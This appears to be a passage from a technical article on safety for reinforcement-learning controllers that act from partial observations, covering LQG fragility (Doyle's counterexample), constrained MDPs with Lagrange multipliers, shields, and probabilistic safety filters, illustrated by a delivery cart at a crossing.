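Some questions a safety engineer would ask are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) includes an example: whether any policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. This remains undecidable even if the policy may use only a finite memory of unspecified size. Some related questions become decidable when the memory is fixed in advance at a small size. One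 is whether such policies can bring the probability of reaching a goal as close to 1 as desired. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) proves that this question is NP-complete, so it is computationally hard but decidable.

These statements are about the worst case. Lusena and colleagues stress that existing algorithms may be both fast and close to optimal on many POMDPs, but are not guaranteed to be so on all of them. A reward designer usually doesn't know the best policy for a given reward, and so can't compare the agent's behaviour with it. If the cart drives blind past a school, C may be too low, or C may be fine and the planner may have missed a better policy.

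In Pariente and Indelman's chase game, two standard planners used the same ordinary reward. The agent spent 2.38 steps per run in the danger area with one planner and 4.03 with the other. A designer who saw only the second result might well have raised the penalty, even though switching planners would have cut the time in danger by two-fifths.

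## Tuning the weights of a controller that works through sensors

At the blind crossing, a wrong figure for the sensor's miss rate delayed the cart by about three seconds per crossing. The same kind of error can do far more damage when a controller corrects a machine's motion many times a second. In a well-known example from control engineering, the best controller for a given reward loses control if the motor pushes 1% harder than expected, and asking for better performance makes the problem worse.

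### A reward with two weights

Suppose the delivery cart has to follow a painted line. It should stay close to the line, and it should not steer violently. Engineers commonly write these two goals as

cost = q × (error)² + r × (effort)²

averaged over time. This is a weighted sum, and only the ratio of the weights matters, so the designer can set r to 1 and adjust q. A large q means holding the line tightly, whatever the effort.

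If the machine is linear, meaning that its motion is a weighted sum of its current state and the effort applied, the best policy sets the effort to a sum of fixed multiples of the numbers in the state. This policy is called the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), and a computer finds the multiples by solving one matrix equation.

The simplest case has a single error x, which grows at a rate equal to x if left alone. The controller applies an effort of −kx, so the error changes at the rate (1 − k)x and dies away if k is greater than 1. The best value is k = 1 + √(1 + q), where q is the weight the designer puts on the error. This is more than 2 even if q is very small, so the best controller pushes more than twice as hard as it needs to for the error to die away.

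That surplus protects the cart against an inaccurate model of its motor. With a fresh battery or a light load, the motor may deliver m times the effort the controller commands. The error then changes at the rate (1 − mk)x and still decays to zero if m is greater than 1/k. The range of m for which a system remains stable is called its gain margin, and here it runs from 1/2 or lower up to infinity.

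MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) give the same guarantee for larger systems with any positive weights, provided that the cost has no term multiplying state by effort. The controller also tolerates a lag of up to 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle, at any frequency. A poor choice of q may make the cart sluggish or jerky, but it doesn't remove these guarantees.

The guarantee assumes that the controller reads the whole state, that it acts continuously, and that the designer adds nothing else to the problem. *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (2026) studies linear controllers that must obey hard safety limits, and it needs a separate design method to certify gain and phase margins.

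### Doyle's counterexample

Most machines can't measure their whole state. The cart may have a noisy reading of its distance from the line and no direct reading of how fast it is drifting. The standard remedy is a Kalman filter, which maintains a belief about the state. In a linear system with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the belief is always a bell curve, so the filter only needs to store a best estimate and its uncertainty. It predicts the next state from its model and the effort the controller just commanded, then moves the estimate partway towards the new reading.

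Feeding that estimate to the LQR gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. An engineer can design the filter and the regulator separately, and the combination is still the best possible policy. This makes LQG one of the few POMDPs that can be solved exactly with little computation. If the controller behaves badly, the cause can't be that the planner missed a better policy.

In 1978, the control engineer John Doyle showed that adding the filter can remove the LQR's protection almost completely. His example has two state variables, x₁ and x₂:

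rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u + w

reading = x₁ + v

cost = q(x₁ + x₂)² + u²

The effort is u, w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and v is sensor noise of intensity 1. The best regulator multiplies both estimates by −f and adds the results, and the best filter corrects both estimates by d times the surprise in the reading, where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

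Now let the motor deliver m times the commanded effort while the filter still assumes that m is 1. The system can be stable only if both of these hold:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

With q and σ both at 60, f and d are both 10, so df is 100. The lower inequality becomes m < 1.01 and the upper one becomes m > 0.92. A motor that pushes 1% too hard or 8% too weakly therefore makes the system unstable, and the error grows without limit. (The two inequalities are necessary but not sufficient. The full stability test puts the lower limit nearer 7%.)

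With the full state, the same system is stable whenever m is greater than 2/f. The table keeps σ at 60 and changes only the designer's weight:

| Weight on performance, q | Safe range of m with the full state | Safe range of m through the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 and above | 0.913 to 1.020 |
| 60 | 0.20 and above | 0.930 to 1.010 |
| 2,300 | 0.04 and above | 0.948 to 1.002 |

Raising q widens the margin when the controller sees everything but narrows it when the controller works through the sensor. However low q is, the system can't tolerate more than 1/16, or 6.25%, of extra gain, because q and σ are positive, which makes f and d each greater than 4 and df greater than 16.

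The trouble arises because the filter uses the controller's own commands. When the motor pushes harder than the model predicts, the filter treats the extra movement as an outside disturbance and corrects its estimate by d times the extra movement. The regulator multiplies that correction by f and sends it back to the motor. When d and f are both high, the loop responds strongly to disturbances and equally strongly to errors in the model.

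The cost function contains no term for this danger. It averages over disturbances and sensor noise but assumes that the model of the motor is exactly right. If a designer raised q because the cart wandered, the cart would follow the line more closely in simulation, and the score would not show the danger.

### Reinforcement learning finds the same controller

An agent that learns by trial and error has no explicit filter or model. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Venkataraman and Seiler tested whether such an agent avoids Doyle's problem. They used a version of his example in which the controller acts every tenth of a second, with q and σ at 1,000. They tried 100,000 random controllers and kept the one with the best score.

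| Controller | Cost compared with the optimum | Gain that destabilises it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | The optimum | 0.07% too high or 2.0% too low |
| Best found by random search | 8% higher | 0.6% too high or 3.7% too low |

The learned controller performed slightly worse than the LQG controller and was slightly less fragile, but no engineer would accept the stability margin of either. A better search would have brought the learned controller closer to the LQG controller and made it more fragile.

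The other example is a simplified flexible aircraft, which is stable even without a controller. Across 100 searches, the learned controllers' costs ranged only from 0.0076 to 0.0087, against an optimum of 0.0072, but their margins for combined gain and timing errors ranged from about 1% to 40%. A designer could hardly have told from the cost alone which of these controllers were safe to use.

### How much data a fragile system needs

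If small errors in the model do so much damage, perhaps the engineer should collect enough data to remove them. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, calculated how much data this takes. A learner receives N recorded runs of a linear system with an unknown parameter and turns them into a controller. Its excess cost is the amount by which that controller's cost exceeds the optimum. For a single unknown parameter, once N is large enough, no learning method can guarantee an expected excess cost below

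H ÷ (4 × I × N)

for every system in a small neighbourhood of the one being studied.

H measures how steeply the cost rises when an engineer designs the controller for a slightly wrong parameter. The Fisher information, I, measures how much one recorded run reveals about the parameter. Learning a good controller therefore takes many runs if the controller is sensitive to something that the data barely show. The bound is close to the best possible, because the usual method, which estimates the parameter and then designs the controller as if the estimate were exact, has an excess cost of only twice the bound when data are plentiful.

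To connect the bound to Doyle's example, Lee and colleagues study a similar system that acts in discrete steps. A single number, s, sets both the sensor's noise and the weight on effort, and the unknown parameter is the strength of the motor. As s shrinks, H grows as

2,048 ÷ s^1.5

while the information per run approaches a constant. Making s a hundred times smaller therefore multiplies the data needed for the same excess cost by a thousand. The optimal cost itself barely changes, so a designer who looked only at the best achievable score would not notice.

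Surprisingly, a better sensor makes learning harder. A controller with a precise sensor and a small penalty on effort reacts very aggressively, so it needs a precise model.

Discrete steps also weaken the LQR's own guarantee. Even with the full state, the regulator in this example tolerates less than 2√s of extra gain, or 2% when s is 0.0001. Partial observation makes the fragility worse. Making s a hundred times smaller multiplies H by about a thousand under partial observation, compared with about ten with the full state.

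Reinforcement learning engineers often handle missing information by stacking, which means giving the agent its last several observations together. Stacking can't beat the bound, which covers every method of turning the recorded data into a fixed linear controller, including one that uses a long history. The filter in Doyle's controller already makes the best possible use of every past reading. The controller lacks knowledge of the motor, and a longer record of the present run doesn't help because the controller never revises its model.

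Memory can still help in other ways. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give the example of a quantity that is multiplied at every step by the same unknown factor, either 1.1 or −1.1. Adding a fixed multiple of the latest reading cannot stabilise the quantity in both cases, but subtracting 0.21 times the reading before that can.

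An earlier paper, *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019), proves that once the model error is small enough, the excess cost of an LQG controller shrinks with the square of that error, so halving the error cuts the excess to a quarter. Both the permitted error and the size of the excess depend on the system, and in Doyle's example the permitted error is tiny. The two results are compatible, and an engineer needs to know which kind of system they have.

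More data also can't correct a model of the wrong form. Lee and colleagues consider an engineer who fixes one number in the motor model at a value that is wrong by ε and estimates only the other. An excess cost proportional to ε² × H remains, however many runs the engineer records.

### Limits that no controller can remove

Doyle's system is fairly easy to control, but the controller that its cost function selects makes it fragile. The LQG cost rules out a controller that would keep the system stable for any m above a half. That controller would ignore the filter and push against the rate of change of the reading with a gain of 4. Its effort would be very noisy, because taking the rate of change amplifies rapid sensor noise, so a practical version would have to smooth the signal and give up some of the margin.

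Other systems stay fragile under any controller. An everyday example is balancing a stick on the palm of the hand. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, calculate how much the worst kind of error in what the eye reports must grow by the time it appears in the stick's movement. For someone looking below the tip, the amplification is at least

e^(τp) × (z + p) ÷ |z − p|

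Here τ is the delay between seeing and acting, and p is the rate at which the stick topples. The speed of swinging at which the point the person is watching stays still while the rest of the stick moves is z, which depends on where the person looks. Looking lower down brings z closer to p, so the swings that matter most become the hardest to see. If the person looks at the tip, the fraction drops out and only the delay term remains.

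With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a stick with an effective length of one metre, the formula gives a minimum amplification of 2.6 for someone watching the tip. Halving the stick's length raises the minimum to 3.9, while keeping the long stick but watching its midpoint raises it to 15.8. Where the person looks therefore matters much more than the stick's length. The formula contains neither q nor r, so no choice of weights can lower these minimums.

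Lee and colleagues mention that systems that respond strongly to pushes in some directions and hardly at all in others also lack robustness under any controller. They also show that a fragile system can be hard to learn. In one of their examples, ξ measures how far apart the equivalents of z and p are. As ξ shrinks, the lower bound on the excess cost from not knowing the system grows as 1/ξ⁴, faster than the optimal cost does. With a fixed amount of data, the excess cost can therefore exceed the optimal cost.

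### Balancing a pole from camera images

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, tested whether learned controllers run into these limits. They simulated a cart that had to keep a one-metre pole upright for ten seconds and hid the top of the pole from the camera. A neural network estimated the position of the highest visible point. The agent received the network's last 200 estimates, covering four seconds, and earned one point for each step the pole stayed up.

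The table gives the share of runs in which the agent lasted the full ten seconds. The second column gives the smallest worst-case amplification for the simulated cart, calculated with their formula.

| Height of the visible point | Minimum amplification | Exact position | Depth camera | Colour camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1 | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 100% | 69% | 0% |
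| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The typical error was 0.03% of the range for the depth camera and 0.25% for the colour camera. At 0.9 metres, this small difference meant that the controller almost always succeeded with the depth camera and almost always failed with the colour camera. Hiding part of the pole and adding noise did more harm together than either did alone, as the theory predicts. Lower viewpoints and noisier images also slowed training.

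The formula doesn't explain the bottom row, because it describes a limit on how well a controller can suppress noise, and the agent failed at 0.7 metres even with exact, noise-free readings. Xu and colleagues suggest that in such hard cases only nearly perfect policies earn a reward worth learning from. The experiment therefore supports a link between the limits of control and the difficulty of learning, but it doesn't show that every failure in the table was unavoidable.

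They also built a controller using robust control, a method of designing for a range of possible models. It did worse than the learned agent in nearly every setting, succeeding 76% of the time with exact readings of the full pole. It often held the pole perfectly when the pole started close to upright and failed immediately when it didn't, because its linear model is accurate only for small angles. However, it needed only a few hundred data points to reach its best performance, while the agent trained for up to 10,000 runs.

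### Making the design less fragile

In 1978, Doyle suggested giving the filter a false description of the noise. In his example, suppose the designer builds the filter as though the disturbance entered only through the motor, with the same intensity of 60. The filter then treats the motor's effect as uncertain and relies less on its predictions of that effect. The extra gain the system tolerates rises from 1% to 12.6%, but the cost under the true disturbance roughly doubles, from 8,000 to 15,900. With a false intensity of 10,000, the tolerance rises to 62% and the cost to more than ten times the optimum. Doyle and Gunter Stein developed the idea into a method called loop transfer recovery.

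The effect of added noise depends on where it enters. Venkataraman and Seiler found that increasing the disturbance in its original position, where it affects both state variables, made the margins smaller. Adding noise everywhere to make a controller more robust could therefore have the opposite effect.

H∞ ("H infinity") control, a form of robust control, minimises the worst amplification at any frequency, whereas LQG minimises an average over random noise. The designer has to state how wrong the model might be, and the resulting controller comes with a guarantee for errors up to that size.

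The LIGO observatory detects gravitational waves with laser beams and suspended mirrors. Each of its detectors has more than 300 controllers, most of them designed by hand. A controller that holds a mirror still also passes on noise from its sensor, which can hide faint signals. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) used a weighted cost to balance steadiness against noise in one of the alignment controllers. They report that optimal solutions tend to lie at the edge of stability, where a small change in the instrument could make them unstable. They therefore added an H∞ requirement to the LQG cost. The resulting controllers had acceptable stability margins and resembled the engineers' hand-made designs.

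Making a controller robust lowers its performance when the model is right. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) describes worst-case controllers as overly conservative in practice and studies a compromise, in which part of the disturbance is random and an imagined adversary chooses the rest within a limit. For controllers with the full state, the paper proves that this loss of performance can be larger when the system is hard to steer. It gives a similar result for estimators, based on how hard the state is to observe. In simulations of controllers that had to both estimate the state and steer the system, the two difficulties made each other worse. Robustness may therefore reduce performance most in the systems that most need it.

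Agents that learn without a model can get a similar benefit from random disturbances during training. Venkataraman and Seiler multiplied the agent's commands by a random number between 1 − b and 1 + b, with b as high as 0.5, and scored each controller by its average performance over these variations. In both of their examples, increasing b widened the margins but made the controller perform worse. The designer still has to choose b, but b is simply how far the motor might differ from the model, whereas the effect of q on safety is hard to guess. Roboticists randomize many features of a simulator at once, and *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026) reports that this cut a simulated lunar lander's worst landing error by more than two-thirds when the controller could not observe the fuel sloshing.

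Another option is to change the sensor, much as someone balancing a stick can look at the tip instead of the midpoint. Lee and colleagues optimise the sensor's design together with the controller. In their example, a sensor that gives more weight to one state variable improves control and makes it less sensitive to errors, but makes the unknown parameter harder to learn. The best design therefore depends on how much data the engineer will have. Finding it exactly would require knowing the parameter in advance, so they suggest planning for the worst plausible value.

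Engineers can also collect better data. In another example, data from the controller's normal operation contained little information about the parameter that mattered. Adding strong random pushes during recording raised the information per run more than 900-fold, though safety limits how strong the pushes can be on a real machine.

### What carries over to learned policies

The exact figures apply only to linear systems. Lee and colleagues' bound also assumes a quadratic cost, Gaussian noise and a linear controller that stays fixed once it is in use. The bound doesn't cover a neural network that adjusts to the motor's strength during a run, and such a network might do better.

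The problem also exists in more general settings. LQG is a special case of reinforcement learning in a POMDP, so no general theorem can guarantee that maximising reward from partial observations will produce a controller with a safe margin. Many nonlinear machines also behave almost linearly close to the state the controller is trying to hold. Xu and colleagues rely on this when they apply the amplification limit to a nearly upright pole, where it constrains a neural network as much as any other controller. The limit is less useful for decisions that involve sudden jumps, such as whether the cart should cross or wait.

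The designer of a learned line-following policy can measure its gain margin by scaling the steering commands up and down in a simulator until the cart loses the line. If a 1% change is enough, raising the weight on staying close to the line is probably the wrong response.

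## Moving safety out of the reward and into constraints and shields

With a penalty, the designer picks C and then finds out how often the cart hits someone. With a constraint, the designer instead sets how often collisions may happen, and the training algorithm searches for the penalty that produces that rate. A shield removes dangerous actions before the agent can choose them. Neither a constraint nor a shield requires the designer to guess C, but a constraint still needs a trustworthy measure of harm, and a shield needs a trustworthy model of the environment.

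### From a limit to a price

A constrained MDP keeps harm separate from reward. Each kind of harm i has its own cost function cᵢ and its own limit dᵢ, and the agent has to

maximise expected return, subject to expected total of cᵢ ≤ dᵢ for every i

In a constrained POMDP, the agent has to do this from observations. If the designer accepts a collision in at most 0.5% of crossings, the cart must lose as few seconds as possible while staying within that limit.

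The usual method brings back a penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, but the algorithm sets its value. In each round, the algorithm first finds the policy with the lowest value of

seconds lost + λ × collisions

It then measures how often that policy collides, and adjusts the price:

new λ = old λ + η × (measured collision rate − 0.005)

The step size η sets how fast the price moves, and λ never drops below zero. With η at 1,000 and λ starting at 0, the search at the crossing runs like this:

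| Round | Price λ | Best policy at that price | Collision rate | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Drive on | 10% | +95 |
| 2 | 95 | Look first | 1% | +5 |
| 116 | 665 | Look first (tied with creeping) | 1% | +5 |
| 117 | 670 | Creep | 0% | −5 |

From then on, the penalty alternates between 665 and 670, and the cart alternates between looking first and creeping. Doing each half the time gives a collision rate of exactly 0.5% and an average loss of 6.7 seconds, the best the cart can do within the limit. The cart has to choose between the two before it looks. If it looked every time and then crept after half of the clear readings, it would have the same collision rate but lose an average of 7.7 seconds.

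A fixed penalty of 665 would not produce this behaviour, because the two policies would score the same and nothing would make the cart divide its trips evenly between them. If the designer forbids mixing the policies, only creeping meets the limit, and the cart loses 10 seconds on every trip. An engineer who stops training and keeps only the latest policy has a similar problem, because that policy's collision rate is either 1% or zero.

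The value λ = 665 is the number of seconds of delay it takes to prevent one more collision with the policies available at this crossing. λ is the same for any limit between zero and 1%, and it is 37 for any limit between 1% and 10%. If the cart could take a second, independent look, λ at a limit of 0.5% would fall to about 250. So λ does not measure how bad a collision is. It is still useful for checking the limit, because a designer who learns that preventing one more collision would add eleven minutes of delay may decide that the limit was too loose.

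In practice, the algorithm has to estimate each policy's collision rate by counting collisions, whereas the table uses exact rates. At a true rate of 0.5%, a thousand crossings produce five collisions on average, but anything from one to nine would be unremarkable, so the collision penalty moves up and down by chance. Collecting such counts is tolerable only in a simulator. If no policy can meet the limit, the penalty keeps rising indefinitely.

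### What a limit on the average permits

Suppose the cart divides its trips equally between this busy crossing and the quiet one, where a person is present 1 time in 100, and the 0.5% limit applies to all trips together. The fastest way to meet the limit is to look first on every trip through the quiet crossing and on nine in ten trips through the busy one, and to creep on the rest. The collision rate is then 0.1% at the quiet crossing and 0.9% at the busy one, which is nearly twice the 0.5% limit.

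If each crossing has its own collision limit of 0.5%, the cart can drive on blind in four out of nine trips at the quiet crossing. A person is there only 1% of the time, so a collision rate of 0.5% means that the cart hits half of the people it meets. The designer probably wanted to limit the risk to a person who is present, which is a different constraint.

The algorithm can also enforce only what it measures. If the bumper registers half of all collisions, a cart that looks first on every trip has a true collision rate of 1% but a measured rate of 0.5%, so it appears to comply.

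An inaccurate belief does similar damage. If the sensor again misses 20% of people but the model uses a miss rate of 10%, an algorithm that computes collision rates from the model still has the cart look before half of its crossings, but this now leads to collisions in 1% of crossings. An algorithm that counted real collisions would raise the penalty for collisions and correct the error, but only after the cart had hit people.

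### Average harm, the chance of harm, and no harm

Limits also differ in what they measure. A limit on expected cost, here the average number of collisions a day, treats the following two carts alike. One makes 100 crossings a day at a collision rate of 0.5%, so it averages half a collision a day. The other has the same average, but it hits nobody on 99 days and fifty people on the hundredth, when its sensor fails.

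A limit on the probability of any collision during the day does distinguish the two carts, but favours the wrong one. If collisions are independent, the first cart has at least one on 39% of days, while the second has a bad day only 1% of the time. This kind of limit suits harms that end the run the first time they occur, such as a spacecraft hitting a wall. Where severity varies, a limit on CVaR would account for how bad the worst days are.

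Under the strictest requirement, harm must be impossible from every state consistent with the agent's observations, no matter how unlikely that state is. The cart's sensor can miss a person, so a clear reading never rules one out, and the cart has to creep every time. Looking is therefore pointless unless the sensor never misses anyone.

### How a shield works without full sight

A shield enforces this strict requirement while the agent runs. It first tracks which states are still possible. After each action, it finds every state the action could have led to from any state in the old set, then removes those that could not have produced the new observation. This resembles the belief update without the probabilities, so a state with a 1% chance counts as much as one with a 99% chance.

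The designer's software must also work out in advance from which sets the agent can guarantee safety. Excluding only the sets that contain a dangerous state is not enough, because danger may already be unavoidable from other sets. A rover with fuel for three steps, for example, will run out if the nearest fuel station is four steps away. The software therefore first discards every set that contains a dangerous state. It then discards any set from which every available action might lead to a discarded set, and repeats this second step until there is nothing left to discard. The remaining sets form the winning region. While the agent runs, the shield blocks any action that could take it out of that region.

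The software has to consider whole sets of possible states because two safe states can form an unsafe set. If the rover has fuel for one step and may be one step east or one step west of the station, each position has a safe move, but no move is safe from both.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) combined such shields with deep reinforcement learning. The shield needs no probabilities, because whether a policy can avoid bad states with certainty depends only on which states are possible. This also makes the problem decidable, unlike the problem of whether a policy can exceed a given probability of success. But the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the number of states. For example, a maze with 37 states has up to 137 billion sets of possible states.

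The shield does need a model of which transitions can happen. If it only has to avoid bad states, the model must include every transition that can occur, and any extra ones just make the shield more cautious. If the shield must also keep the goal within reach, the model has to contain exactly the real transitions, because an imaginary exit could make a trap look safe. Both guarantees assume that the model is right about what the sensor can report. If the cart's model left out the possibility that the sensor misses someone, a clear reading would remove "person" from the set, the shield would let the cart drive on, and the cart would hit someone in 1% of crossings even with the shield on.

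Carr and colleagues tested agents in six small grid worlds, including a maze with hidden traps and a rover with limited fuel. The table shows how many runs out of 5,000 included a violation of the safety rule, averaged over the six worlds.

| Training | Unsafe runs while learning | Unsafe runs after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly after 1,000 runs | 1,867 | 502 |
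| Shield withdrawn gradually after 1,000 runs | 27 | 5 |

The zeros confirm the theorem, since the model was correct. The third row is more informative. An agent that has always had a shield has never experienced the consequences of a bad action, so it relies on the shield and causes accidents without it. If the shield is withdrawn gradually, the agent makes a few mistakes and learns from them. Those mistakes may be acceptable in a simulator, or where the shield was stricter than necessary, but 27 collisions would be too many for a real cart.

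The shield also helped agents learn. In the maze, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one, which could not crash, reached the goal after about 47. Shielded agents therefore found the rare reward much sooner. Showing the agent the set of possible states without blocking any actions helped less and did not prevent accidents.

A shield does not guide the agent toward its goal, however. In a game where the agent must reach an exit while avoiding a faster robot, a random agent reached the exit about 1% of the time without a shield and only 8% with one. The shield barely improved the trained agent's score in that game, because it blocked actions that would very rarely have led to a collision. A shield that only enforces avoidance can even end up blocking every action.

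### Shields built from smaller pieces

Because the number of sets grows so quickly, *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the environment into parts, such as the four quarters of a maze, and computes a shield for each. Each part includes the states just across its border, which are needed to determine whether leaving is safe. If the agent might be in either of two quarters, it can take only actions that both shields allow.

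For a maze with 257 states, dividing the shield cut the computation from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. For a maze with 401 states, the computation took 1,605 seconds with the divided shield and had not finished after 100,000 seconds with the single one. The paper describes the gain as two orders of magnitude in the size of the environment. Where its results give the largest environment that each shield could handle, the gain is at most a factor of about five, from 9,690 states to 49,235.

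The divided shields also prevented violations, but fewer runs succeeded during learning: 75%, compared with 90% under a single shield. After learning, both reached 95%. The researchers chose the divisions by hand, and they warn that a shielded agent can still break the safety rule if the real environment's transitions differ from the model's.

### Accepting a small chance of harm

A robot that starts with little idea of its position can seldom rule out danger completely, so a strict shield may never let it move. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, limit the probability of harm instead. Their robot uses three controllers to reach a goal without entering a forbidden area. The first steers towards the goal as if the robot's average position estimate were exact. The second, which they train by reinforcement learning with a reward for reducing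 uncertainty, steers towards places where the sensors work well. The third is a safety filter that represents the robot's belief about its position as thousands of particles and changes the command as little as possible while keeping a chosen share of them, such as 99%, out of the forbidden area.

They ran 100 simulations of each of two tasks. In the first, the robot moves along a line and gets its clearest readings right beside the forbidden area. In the second, it moves in a plane and measures its distance from an antenna. A run succeeds if the robot reaches the goal and never enters the forbidden area.

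| Controllers in use | Success on the line | Success with the antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Head for the goal | 51% | 33% |
| Head for the goal, with safety filter | 51% | 5% |
| Head for the goal, gathering information | 3% | 40% |
| All three | 99% | 95% |
| Best planner with a limit on expected cost | 56% | 0% |

With the safety filter but no information gathering, the antenna robot stayed safe in 98% of runs but almost never became certain enough to pass the forbidden area. The robot on the line went straight into danger when it gathered information without the filter. The comparison with the planners in the last row is less informative, because they solve a different problem and had to use distances in place of reward and cost.

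The filter's guarantee covers only the interval between one sensor reading and the next, so the risk accumulates over a run. With five readings a second, a ten-second run has 50 intervals, and a 99% guarantee for each gives only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, for the whole run. To guarantee 99% for the run, the designer would need 99.98% per interval, which takes at least 5,000 particles. The robots did much better than the guarantee, staying safe in at least 98% of runs.

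In a third task, where the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls, Vahs and colleagues lowered the requirement to 90% per interval because otherwise the robot would not have moved. Over 50 intervals, that requirement guarantees almost nothing, although the robot avoided the forbidden area in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the settings. The researchers chose the acceptable risk by finding a value that let the robot work, much as designers tune a penalty.

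The method needs a model of the robot's motion, a model of its sensors and a map. If any of these is wrong, the robot may be in the forbidden area even though the filter keeps the particles out of it. The guarantee also assumes that the particles are fair samples of the true belief and that a safe command always exists. Vahs and colleagues made the method work on a real robot, a platform that floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness. It found its way to a repair station by sensing its collisions with the walls.

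### What the agent has to remember

Filters that track thousands of particles need a lot of computation, and an environment with continuous positions may have infinitely many sets of possible states. Some researchers therefore look for a smaller memory that is still enough for safety. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions*, by Pan, Wang and colleagues (2027), treats control as a game against an opponent who may choose any disturbance and sensor error the model allows.

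Their introductory example shows that an agent may not need to know its exact state to act safely. A robot approaches a wall with two doors, one between heights 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. It gets a single height reading early on, which is either exactly 1 too high or exactly 1 too low, and it never learns which. It can still get through every time by remembering the reading, adjusting it for its own later movements, and steering until the adjusted figure is between 1 and 2. The robot is then at the lower door if the reading was too high and at the upper door if it was too low. A controller that treated the two errors as equally likely and steered its average estimate into either door would hit the wall every time.

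Their program, Verena, automatically finds what to remember and what the remembered value implies about the hidden state, then computes a strategy that is safe for every state consistent with that memory. On 30 tasks, including drone flight and the descent of a Mars lander, it solved 29, with a median time of 15.6 seconds. Solving a task could mean proving that no safe strategy exists, which was true of ten of the 30. If none exists, no penalty or training method can make the task safe under the same assumptions, so the reward designer has to improve the sensor, relax the requirement or justify tighter bounds on the disturbances.

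The guarantee holds only within those bounds, so it no longer applies if a real gust is stronger than the model allows. If the designer widens the bounds to allow for this, the program may find that no strategy is safe, as it did when the lander's touchdown sensor became too unreliable.

Learned controllers often remember only the last few observations. Pan and colleagues tested Verena with that kind of memory on a larger set of 45 tasks. It solved 60% of them with the last two observations and no more with three, compared with 98% when it chose its own memory. In the door example, the robot needs a reading from six steps earlier.

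Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, nevertheless rely on recent history, and need neither a belief nor a model of the environment's transitions. A learned predictor estimates, for each possible action, the risk ρ of a safety violation in the near future. The controller rules out actions whose predicted risk is above a threshold, 0.25 in their tests with insulin doses. It also keeps several estimates of each action's value and combines the highest and the lowest:

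value = (1 − ρ) × highest estimate + ρ × lowest estimate

If the estimates for a dose range from 6 to 10 and the risk is 0.2, the dose scores 9.2. A riskier dose with the same estimates would score lower. If every action's predicted risk exceeds the threshold, the controller takes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

In tests on simulated diabetes patients, whose meals the controller can't see, the method kept adults in the healthy glucose range 82.0% of the time, compared with 80.4% for a conventional feedback controller and 74.4% for a planner that tracked a belief. These differences are small next to the variation between patients. The method took about a tenth of the belief planner's computing time. However, adults spent 4.2% of the time with dangerously low glucose, more than twice the 1.9% under the two safest learning methods. Hand-written rules also blocked insulin when glucose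 was low or falling, so the safety didn't come from the learned predictor alone.

In 98% of cases, the predictor placed an action on the same side of the threshold as the risk that Liu and colleagues calculated afterwards. But that calculation applied the controller's own risk formula to the actual next glucose reading, so a flaw in the formula would affect both the prediction and the check. Their theory assumes that the influence of older events fades exponentially. Where it doesn't, as with the single height reading at the doors, two situations with different risks can give the predictor the same input, and no amount of training data will let it distinguish them.

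### Goals that stay in the reward

Once a constraint handles collisions, the designer still has to balance the cart's remaining goals of moving quickly and carrying parcels smoothly. *Safe and Balanced*, by Gu, Sel and colleagues (2025), defines the best policies here as those that meet every limit and are not dominated by any other policy that does.

Their training method uses no multiplier. As long as the policy roughly meets all its limits, each update is meant to improve performance on the goals. If the policy breaks a limit, the next update only reduces that violation. The cart would therefore never accept extra collisions for more speed or smoothness, however large the gain.

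The policy update that most improves speed may make the ride rougher, and if one goal's scores are much larger than the other's, a plain weighted average of the updates mostly follows that goal. Gu and colleagues look for an update that makes the smallest gain among the goals as large as possible while staying close to the weighted average. They also built a benchmark of simulated robots with several goals and safety limits, on which they report a better balance of reward and safety than two earlier methods. The designer still supplies the weights, and they assume that the agent sees the full state and that at least one policy meets every limit.

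### How much reward safety takes away

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) compares penalties against limits for agents that see only through a forward-facing camera. The benchmark uses the Doom video game engine and has six tasks, each with three difficulty levels. In one task, the agent fires rockets at distant targets and incurs a cost for harming bystanders. In another, it gathers health items and incurs a cost for picking up poison. The table gives the average reward, with the average cost in brackets.

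| Training method | Rockets, easiest level | Health items, hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore costs | 78.6 (41.1) | 53.2 (68.3) |
| Subtract costs from the reward | 68.7 (24.0) | 0.01 (0.02) |
| Limit, with a multiplier | 29.1 (5.6) | 8.0 (9.7) |
| Limit, with a steadier multiplier | 43.3 (5.0) | 13.5 (5.1) |

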